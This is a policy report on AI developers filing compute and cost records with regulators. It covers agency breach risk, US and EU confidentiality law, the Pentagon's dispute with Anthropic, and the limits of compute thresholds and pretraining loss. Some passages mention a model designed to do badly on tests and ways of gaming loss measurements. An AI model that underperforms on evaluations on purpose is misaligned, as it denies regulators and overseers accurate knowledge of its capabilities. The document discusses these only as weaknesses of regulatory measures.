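| SEC, 2016 | Thousands of test filings | Yes, according to prosecutors | At least $4.1 million in illegal trading profits |
| European Medicines Agency, 2020 | Vaccine documents and internal e-mails | Yes | Publication online, with some e-mails altered |
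| US officials' e-mail, 2023 | About 60,000 State Department e-mails, and mailboxes at Commerce and elsewhere | Possibly | Espionage; no published harm to companies |
| OCC, 2023 to 2025 | About 150,000 e-mails | Yes | Banks restricted what they sent |
| CISA chemical tool, January 2024 | A device connected to site security plans | Possibly, but CISA found no sign of it | Cost of notifying plants and protecting staff from identity theft |
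| US Treasury, disclosed December 2024 | Unclassified documents | Unknown | None reported for companies |
| European Commission, March 2026 | 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data | Claimed by the attackers, unconfirmed | Exposure of personal data |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Names and e-mail addresses | None reported | About ten days of disruption |

All eight cases involve federal or European bodies, so they don't show how well New York or Illinois will protect their new registers, though those registers will hold little worth stealing.

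### Are developers any safer?

Developers already hold every record they would give to a regulator, along with the model weights, training data and software. A thief who can break into the developer has little reason to steal a summary from the government. The security risk added by reporting therefore depends on whether the regulator is easier to break into than the developer.

Microsoft and Google, which both now develop large AI models, have also suffered serious breaches. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the 2023 theft and that its security culture was inadequate. In 2021 the same hackers had entered Microsoft's corporate network through the computer of an engineer from a company Microsoft had acquired. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another state-backed group had accessed its corporate e-mail and some of its source code. Google lost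 intellectual property in a Chinese campaign that began in 2009 and hit more than two dozen companies.

These cases do not show whether a typical developer is more or less secure than a typical regulator. The two may depend on the same supplier, just as the OCC and the Commerce Department both relied on Microsoft. But sending a record to a regulator can only add to the risk, because the developer keeps its own copy. Suppose the developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing the record in a given year and the regulator has a 1 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99, or 5.95 per cent, so filing raises the risk by slightly less than one percentage point.

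That figure understates the risk that the regulator's copy poses to the industry as a whole. A single breach of the regulator may expose every developer's records, which makes it a more attractive target than any one developer, particularly for a foreign government that wants to compare the leading companies.

### How small risks add up

The risk grows with the number of agencies that hold a record and the number of years they keep it. If each agency has the same yearly chance *p* of a leak, the chance of at least one leak among *n* agencies over *t* years is:

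1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If five agencies keep a record for five years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 per cent.

| Who holds the record, and for how long | 0.1% yearly chance | 1% yearly chance | 3% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, five years | 0.5% | 4.9% | 14% |
| One agency, ten years | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26% |
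| Five agencies, five years | 2.5% | 22% | 53% |
| Five agencies, ten years | 4.9% | 39% | 78% |

Agencies keep records for a long time. The personnel records in CISA's chemical tool went back to December 2015, so the oldest were more than eight years old when the intruder broke in. However, the formula gives only the chance of a leak, and the harm from a leak shrinks as some records become outdated.

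The formula also assumes that a breach at one agency makes a breach at another no more likely, but in the 2023 theft one stolen key opened mailboxes at 22 organisations. If all five agencies used the same e-mail provider, and a failure there was the only way in, they would all leak together or not at all. The chance of at least one leak over five years would then be 4.9 per cent instead of 22 per cent. Losing five identical copies is not much worse than losing one, but if each agency held a different part of the record, the thief could put the parts together.

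The risk of a breach in one year is not independent of the risk in other years. An intruder stayed in the systems of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for 21 months, so one break-in covered parts of three calendar years. A breach may also change the risk of another, because the agency may improve its security or the thief may use what they learnt to return.

The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the eight breaches in the table cannot be used to calculate a real rate. They are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and a rate would also require a count of the agencies that held similar records for years without losing them. Some of those agencies may have lost records without knowing it, as the OCC had before Microsoft contacted it.

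## What officials may lawfully do with the records, and how they could misuse them

American and European law protects a developer's records mainly by restricting disclosure. It does much less to prevent secondary use, in which officials collect a record for one purpose and use it for another. No public evidence shows that officials have misused an AI developer's compute or cost filings. But in 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over contract terms, and two courts disagreed about whether that was lawful. Developers therefore have some reason to ask how else officials might use the information they hold.

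### The Defense Production Act

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from companies to assess whether industry can support national defense. In its Federal Register notice, the department promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d) of the Act.

Section 705(d), in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, protects information if the President considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". This exception is broad, and the subsection doesn't require the President to warn the company, hear its objections or explain the decision. Anyone who willfully violates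 the ban on disclosure faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The section also limits what officials may collect. Before they demand information, they must define the inquiry's scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. However, the section does not require them to use the information only for that purpose once they have it.

It is less clear whether section 705(d) stops one agency from passing a filing to another. Until 1992 the subsection had a second paragraph, covering data from the price controls of the early 1950s, that barred disclosure to "another Federal agency" as well as to the public, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The remaining text does not mention other agencies. A court could still read "disclosed" to cover sharing between agencies, but the old paragraph suggests that Congress spelled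 out such a ban when it wanted one.

The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date after the latest extension, and does not list section 705 among the permanent parts. The Act still seems to be in use, since CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported in October that the administration planned to use the Act's funding to raise fuel production. Even if the Act lapses, the power to demand information continues for two years afterwards.

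### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority. It also protects information about a company's operations, confidential statistical data and expenditures, so it covers cost records and probably compute totals. An official who breaks the law loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

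The main exception is for disclosures authorised by law, so another statute or a valid regulation can permit a release. The Act is hard to enforce. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove that the official disclosed confidential information. An official who acts on a filing without telling anyone would not meet that requirement. Nextgov's *What is the Trade Secrets Act?* (1996) described prosecutions as rare. The Supreme Court held in Chrysler Corp. v. Brown (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information unlawfully.

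### Public requests after Argus Leader

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and other confidential commercial or financial information.

For decades, most courts treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when two conditions hold:

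- the owner customarily and actually keeps it private
- the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy

The Court left open whether the second condition is always necessary.

A developer that has never published a model's compute would meet the first condition, and the promise in the Commerce proposal would have met the second. DeepSeek could not claim confidentiality for the chip-hours it has already published. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to keep their compute secret, since disclosing it voluntarily weakens their claim to keep similar figures private.

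A 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. This may make little difference to compute records, since the Trade Secrets Act usually bars officials from releasing information that falls under Exemption 4. The exemption applies only to public requests. It doesn't restrict how officials use the records, and agencies can't use it to withhold records from Congress.

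### When disclosure is a taking of property

If the government reveals a company's trade secret, the company may be able to claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984) that such property can include trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on the safety of its pesticides. The law allowed the agency to disclose much of the data and to use it when assessing competitors' applications. Whether this was a taking depended on the protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

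| Date of filing | Legal promise at the time | Was disclosure or use a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No explicit promise of secrecy | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly, if it broke the promise |
| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection, with the limits stated in advance | No |

The Trade Secrets Act was in force throughout, but the Court did not consider it a promise of secrecy to companies that file data. A specific promise like the one in the Commerce proposal would help a developer more. If officials published a developer's filing without a presidential determination, the developer would have a plausible claim. The claim would be weaker if the President had made a determination, because the law already contained that exception when the developer filed.

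A new law could avoid most claims by stating from the start that the regulator will publish compute totals, but that might not always be enough. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists.

Compensation also cannot make the information secret again, and a developer would have to prove what the secret was worth. The compute total of a model already on sale might be worth very little.

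### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* binds the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and they have three further duties:

- They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk of AI systems and exercise their powers.
- They must protect the data with adequate and effective cybersecurity measures.
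- They must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

The first duty could prevent the Commission from demanding full accounts. The Act classifies models by compute, not development cost, so the Commission would find it hard to argue that an itemised cost record was strictly necessary.

Article 78 has several exceptions. Trade secrets lose protection in cases listed in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as some whistleblowing. Authorities may still exchange information with each other, issue warnings and meet their duties under criminal law. They may also share confidential information, which could include compute figures, with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if a confidentiality agreement is in place.

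Article 78 sets no penalty for an official who breaks it. The EU's treaties and staff rules separately require professional secrecy, so an official could face disciplinary action, and a company could sue the EU for damages. The EU's law on public access to documents lets the Commission withhold documents if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

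### Who decides what is secret

Companies have an incentive to claim too much secrecy. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that companies should have to justify each claim, and that a public authority should decide whether to accept it and give reasons that a court can review. They mainly discuss the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires, but their argument also applies to compute filings.

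Margoni and King rely partly on CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a credit-scoring company refused to explain fully how it had used a person's data because the answer would reveal trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must at least give the disputed information to an authority or court, which would then weigh the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Margoni and King also note that courts in several EU countries have rejected vague claims, such as that "all company information" is a trade secret.

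On this view, a developer could not withhold a compute figure from the Commission by calling it secret. Article 78 limits what officials may pass on, not what the developer must file. The developer also could not mark a whole itemised record confidential and expect every line to qualify. A list of failed experiments would have a strong claim to secrecy, but a compute total that outsiders had already estimated closely would have a weaker one.

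This approach works well against companies that exaggerate, but less well against officials who misuse what they receive, because it gives them more information and depends on them to judge it fairly. Court review helps only if the company learns there is something to challenge.

### State public-records laws

Under California's SB 53, the state's Public Records Act does not apply to safety incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use of models, or whistleblowers' reports, none of which are compute records. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

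The ownership statements required by New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain little that is secret. If either state also asked for compute totals, a developer would probably have to rely on the state's general exemption for commercial information. New York's exemption covers trade secrets and information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Illinois's also requires competitive harm.

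These tests resemble the federal one that the Supreme Court rejected in Argus Leader. The same compute total could therefore be exempt from release in Washington but not in New York or Illinois. A developer would find it especially hard to show that releasing a figure for a two-year-old model could still harm it.

### Most of the rules restrict disclosure rather than use

| Rule | What it protects | Main exceptions | Consequence of a breach | Does it limit use inside government? |
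|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Information companies supply under the Act | Presidential determination | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Not expressly |
| Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets, operations, expenditures and similar information | Disclosures the law authorises | Fine, up to a year in prison, loss of job | No |
| Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | Confidential commercial information | Does not apply to Congress | No set penalty; a company can ask a court to block release | No |
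| Fifth Amendment, under Monsanto | Trade secrets filed under a promise of secrecy | No promise, or limits stated in advance | Compensation | Only if the use breaks a promise |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Warnings, exchanges between authorities, criminal law, foreign regulators | None in the article | Partly, through necessity and deletion |
| California SB 53 | Incident, internal-risk and whistleblower reports | Transfers to other public bodies | None in the exemption | No |

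Article 78 comes closest to limiting secondary use, because it requires officials to delete data once its original purpose has ended. But it doesn't expressly forbid them to use the data for something else before then. By contrast, EU competition law, under Regulation 1/2003, generally allows the Commission to use information from its investigations only for the purpose for which it acquired the information.

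Secondary use can also be good policy. If officials learned from an AI safety filing that a foreign military was secretly training a large model, few people would want them to ignore it. But the same freedom lets officials use filings for purposes that have little to do with safety.

### How officials could misuse the records

The Commerce proposal stated its purposes so broadly that some uses developers might dislike would not have counted as secondary. Commerce planned to use the filings to decide whether the government should encourage particular types of model, which models were secure enough for defense products, and whether the defense industry needed more investment. The Bureau of Industry and Security also administers export controls, so its officials could have used reports of cluster sizes to decide how many chips American companies could sell abroad, and section 705(d) would not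 clearly have stopped them.

A government that buys AI could also use the records to negotiate lower prices. Suppose the Pentagon pays $15 per million tokens for the dense one-trillion-parameter model described earlier, which costs very roughly $5.60 per million tokens to run. An official who learned the model's size from an itemised record could estimate that cost and push for a much lower price. That might save taxpayers money, but the developer would have weakened its bargaining position by submitting what it thought was a safety filing.

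An official who gives a company's records to a competitor is plainly breaking the law. It is harder to stop an official from using the records to help a competitor without disclosing them. For example, an official who knew when a company planned to release its next model could schedule a large contract award just before that date, to the benefit of a rival.

Officials could also trade on what they read. News that a company planned a $3 billion computing cluster might raise the share price of a small supplier. The Defense Production Act bans speculating with confidential information, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, but the ban mentions only commodity exchanges. General insider-trading law covers shares, and the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that federal officials are not exempt.

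An official who leaves to work for a reporting company's rival will still remember what was in the records. The Trade Secrets Act, as reproduced in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*, applies to a person "being an officer or employee of the United States". It also covers private-sector staff on loan to an agency, even after the loan ends, but it doesn't mention ordinary officials who have left. Section 705(d) applies to "any person", so it would probably cover them. General trade-secret law might too, although it would be hard to catch a former official who only avoids repeating the reporting company's failed experiments.

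The Defense Production Act also allows the government to appoint unpaid experts who have private employers, mostly as advisers. Agencies must publish each expert's name and employer, and the expert must disclose financial interests. Publication would at least let a developer see whether someone from a rival had joined the agency that held its records.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

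The most serious fear is that officials will use their powers to retaliate against a company that has displeased them. The Anthropic dispute is the best recent evidence about this, although it was not centrally about compute or cost records.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to replace these prohibitions with permission for "all lawful uses". At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

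Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude within days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. It found that officials wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum of complaints about the company's contract terms, its conduct in negotiations and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had originally argued that Anthropic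 might interfere with its models during military operations. It later gave up most of that argument, leaving a claim that it could not trust the company. The court found that Anthropic had no access to models once they were deployed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil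 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The difference in statutes explains only part of the disagreement, because both courts considered whether the government had violated the Constitution. The appeals court gave much more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it had contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict.

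Nothing in either court's publicly reported reasons suggests that officials used filed compute or cost records. Anthropic would have been no safer if it had never filed any. The Pentagon already held sensitive information about the company, having vetted it for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, but the reasons in the Pentagon's memorandum came from the negotiations and the press.

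The case still weakens any argument that depends on officials showing restraint. Hegseth's threat involved the same Act that the Commerce Department had relied on to keep developers' filings secret. Legal remedies can also be slow. Anthropic waited six months for its first final judgment, and a second court then ruled against it. Its case was unusually easy to document because the President and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. If an official quietly used a confidential filing to choose a target or time a threat, the developer might never find out.

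### Unpublished criteria for releasing models

Secret rules make secondary use even harder to detect. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, which led to a framework for reviewing new models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework. Conner writes that it was unclear which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

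The public therefore does not know whether compute or cost affects these reviews. If either does, a developer might file a figure for one purpose and officials might use it to delay a release. Without published criteria, the developer could not easily show that officials had misread the figure or treated a rival more favourably. Officials may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. However, developers need to know a compute threshold in order to comply with it.

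### Tax, drug and bank secrets

Governments already hold company secrets at least as valuable as compute records. Tax authorities know companies' profits, drug regulators know how manufacturers make their medicines, and bank examiners know which banks are in trouble. These systems have worked for decades without driving companies out of business, so there is little reason to treat a two-digit compute figure as uniquely dangerous.

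But some of these secrets have stronger legal protection than AI filings would. American tax law specifies which officials may see a return and for what purpose. An official who illegally discloses a return can go to prison for up to five years. Looking at a return without authority is also a crime, and taxpayers can sue for damages. American drug law forbids anyone from using a manufacturer's trade secrets for personal advantage, and generally forbids officials from revealing them outside the health department. Section 705(d) has no equivalent to either rule.

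Even strict rules do not always prevent officials from putting records to new uses. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to give immigration officials taxpayers' addresses, and a federal judge halted the practice that November. The judge had detailed statutory limits to enforce. A developer challenging secondary use under section 705(d) would have much less to rely on.

Bank supervision is a closer match because regulators may share confidential records with each other and a few companies dominate the industry. Bank supervision also depends on trust, as the banks' reaction to the breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency showed.

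AI reporting differs from tax reporting in two other ways. Millions of people and companies file tax returns, but only a handful of developers train the largest models, so officials can easily single one out. The Defense Department, which might have received some of the Commerce filings, also buys AI models, whereas tax inspectors rarely negotiate contracts with the taxpayers they inspect.

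## What regulators gain from the records

Officials could use compute and cost records to decide which developers a law covers, when to examine an upcoming model and where to set the next threshold. They could also use them to check whether a developer has under-counted and to track how fast the field is moving. A notice or a total figure is enough for most of these purposes. Officials need an itemised record mainly to catch under-counting, and the developer can keep that record for inspection instead of filing it. It is not clear from public accounts whether a filed record has ever changed an official decision.

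### Which record each decision needs

A notice is enough to establish that a law covers a developer, provided the developer counted its compute correctly. Officials can usually guess that the largest developers are above 10^26 operations, so notices are most useful for identifying companies they had not suspected.

Catching a developer that counted wrongly is harder. Suppose the developer of the 40,000-chip run claimed 30 per cent utilisation instead of 40. Its total would fall from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.2 × 10^25, just under the American threshold. Outside estimates are accurate to within a factor of three at best, so officials could not use one to prove the figure wrong. They would need the record behind the figure and the logs of the run. Cost records can also help, because officials can work out from a cloud bill how many chip-hours the developer bought. If the developer files nothing, officials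 must rely on outside evidence, such as a cloud company's account of its customers' usage.

Officials need to know roughly when training will end to schedule tests of a coming model, and a developer could include that date in a notice. They also need each model's total training compute to decide which to examine first. If developers only sent a notice on reaching 10^26 operations, officials could not distinguish a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations from one trained with 2 × 10^27. Heim and Koessler think it is most important to cover models larger than any before them, because these may have dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict.

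Total figures also help a regulator choose its next threshold. GovAI's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. If a regulator received only notices that those 81 models had passed 10^26, it could not tell how many of them a threshold of 10^27 would cover, but with totals it could count them. The European Commission could act on such a count, because the AI Act lets it amend the threshold through a delegated act. Totals are less useful to a regulator that wants to lower its threshold, since developers do not report models below the current one.

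Totals collected over several years would show how fast training compute is growing. To explain why models are improving, officials would also need a breakdown by type of work and evidence of what the models can do.

| Decision | Least disclosure that is enough | What officials still need |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Notice | Outside evidence about developers that do not file |
| Whether a developer has under-counted | Itemised record kept for inspection | Logs or bills to check it against |
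| When to examine a coming model | Notice with a date, or a total figure to set priorities | Tests of the model |
| Where to set the next threshold | Total figure | Evidence of what models of each size can do |
| How fast the field is moving | Total figures for growth in compute; a breakdown to explain progress | Test results or other measures of capability |

Officials can make all of these decisions without requiring developers to file an itemised record for every model. Filing would save officials from having to request records and let them compare developers, but it would also give the government the most sensitive information.

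### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Officials cannot test a model's capabilities before it exists, and even afterwards a developer can choose favourable tests or design the model to do badly on tests. A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and planned data before training starts. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will generally get a less capable model from the same algorithms.

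Outsiders can check compute without learning much else. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the model's architecture or training data. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use a more refined measure, "effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in algorithms, partly because researchers have not agreed how to measure it and partly because checking it may require developers to reveal more secrets.

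They also call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, but each of these relationships is loose. Harm also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger duties such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results would determine which safety measures the developer needed. A developer might have to take a few precautions at the start, but could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they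 pose, although a large audience does not prove that a platform is harmful.

On this view, a total of 3 × 10^26 operations would be enough reason to ask a developer for its test results, but not enough to block the model's release.

### What a compute total misses

The computer scientist Sara Hooker is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises her argument that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted" because the link between compute and risk is poorly understood and changing fast. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed the existing rules and overlooked the limited role that a threshold can play.

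One objection is that a training total leaves out the compute spent when people use a model. The dense one-trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to generate a token, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^15. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. A user can also ask for many answers and keep the best, and neither method changes the model's training total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

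Distillation can also produce a capable model with a low compute total, unless the rules include the teacher model's compute. Fine-tuning can add dangerous skills, typically using less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training.

Better algorithms are a more general problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If it fell threefold each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations after three years using about 3.7 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. If it fell tenfold, 10^23 would be enough. Epoch AI warns that its estimates are very uncertain and that changing the statistical assumptions could move some by almost a factor of ten.

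Small developers may not get the full benefit of algorithmic improvements, though. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work better in larger training runs. In his made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. To the extent that real improvements follow this pattern, the most capable models will still come from the largest runs, and a high threshold will still cover them. It will not cover later models that are only as capable as today's best.

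Regulators cannot solve this just by lowering the threshold every year. A lower threshold would keep covering models of the same capability, but as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, it would also bring in start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler point out that society may also become better at handling such models, which could allow the threshold to stay the same or even rise. Total figures can help officials count the developers each threshold would affect, but they need other evidence to decide which models are dangerous.

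These objections are strongest when a government uses compute to decide which models are safe, and weaker when crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to file a short report, because an unnecessary report is a small burden. Missing a dangerous model is still a serious failure, so a regulator also needs a way to cover models below the threshold. The European Commission can already designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users.

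### Capability has grown without much more pre-training

Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to count only pre-training compute is outdated, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and Heim and Koessler thought it was not worth measuring.

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, so a regulator that ranked the two OpenAI models by compute would have put the less capable one first. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI made GPT-5 the best model of its time mainly by increasing post-training, which had been a small part of the total and brought large gains. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about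 equally well after pre-training but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern across the field. Capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and spent more compute on each answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the timing does not show how much each contributed. One of the study's four measures, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

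The European and Californian rules also count training after pre-training, so their totals include part of what Heim and Koessler would have left out. But regulators cannot tell from a single total how a developer divided its compute between the stages, and 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning may add much more capability than another 10^25 of pre-training.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

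In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that pre-training itself had begun to improve much faster. The evidence was its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss per token is:

Loss = −(1/*T*) × the sum of ln(*p*) over all the tokens

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

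The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

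There are several possible explanations:

- **More compute and a backlog of research.** The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.
- **More efficient training.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks greater compute efficiency, rather than more compute, is a large part of the acceleration in AI research.
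- **A flaw in the measurement.** Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and it changed the way its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Compute totals would help regulators tell whether a model improved because of more compute or because of better methods or data, which a graph of loss against release dates cannot show. Suppose two models came out six months apart and the second had a much lower loss. If the second took ten times as much compute, that might explain most of the improvement. If it took the same amount, the developer must have found better methods or data.

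Loss is also an unreliable guide to capability. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which its models became far more useful. The recent break in loss may instead overstate the change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note, reports that two broad indices of capability do not show the same break. METR tentatively attributes this discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

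The evidence of the past two years therefore weakens the case for treating a compute total as a measure of capability. It gives officials more reason to collect totals alongside test results, so they can see how much capability developers get from each unit of compute. It also supports slightly more detailed records. If developers reported pre-training and later training separately, officials would learn far more about the source of progress than they would from one total, without needing a list of every experiment.

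### Why regulators could not simply collect loss figures

If loss shows progress that compute misses, a regulator might prefer to ask for loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed something similar in *Perplexity and Intelligence* when he published the company's record. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

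Comparing developers is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,400. If one model divides the passage into 2,000 tokens and the other into 2,500, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look better in a simple comparison of loss per token.

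A developer could also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, so its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter. They expect that auditors would notice this crude trick but might have to read the training code and data to find a subtler one. That would expose more secrets than checking a compute total. However, they think an independent body could easily create a common test sample for all developers.

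In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December and described the measure's limits, including that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss and compute totals work better together than alone, because compute totals that include reinforcement learning cover that gap, while loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods that compute totals miss.

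Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he judged shared safety measures more urgent. The decision makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could never safely give a regulator a compute total. However, OpenAI chose what to publish and when, which a company required to file its plans could not do.

### Filings on automated research

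Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed a different kind of compute record in August 2026. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is ARI's blueprint for a federal law covering developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The 40,000-chip run would meet both conditions on its own. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

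The blueprint would require these developers to report how much of their research AI systems have taken over. ARI wants this information because automated research could speed up every other risk, possibly faster than the government could update its safety standards. It also hopes to settle whether using AI to improve AI leads to runaway progress or soon stalls. Most of the evidence now comes from systems that developers use internally and have reasons to keep private.

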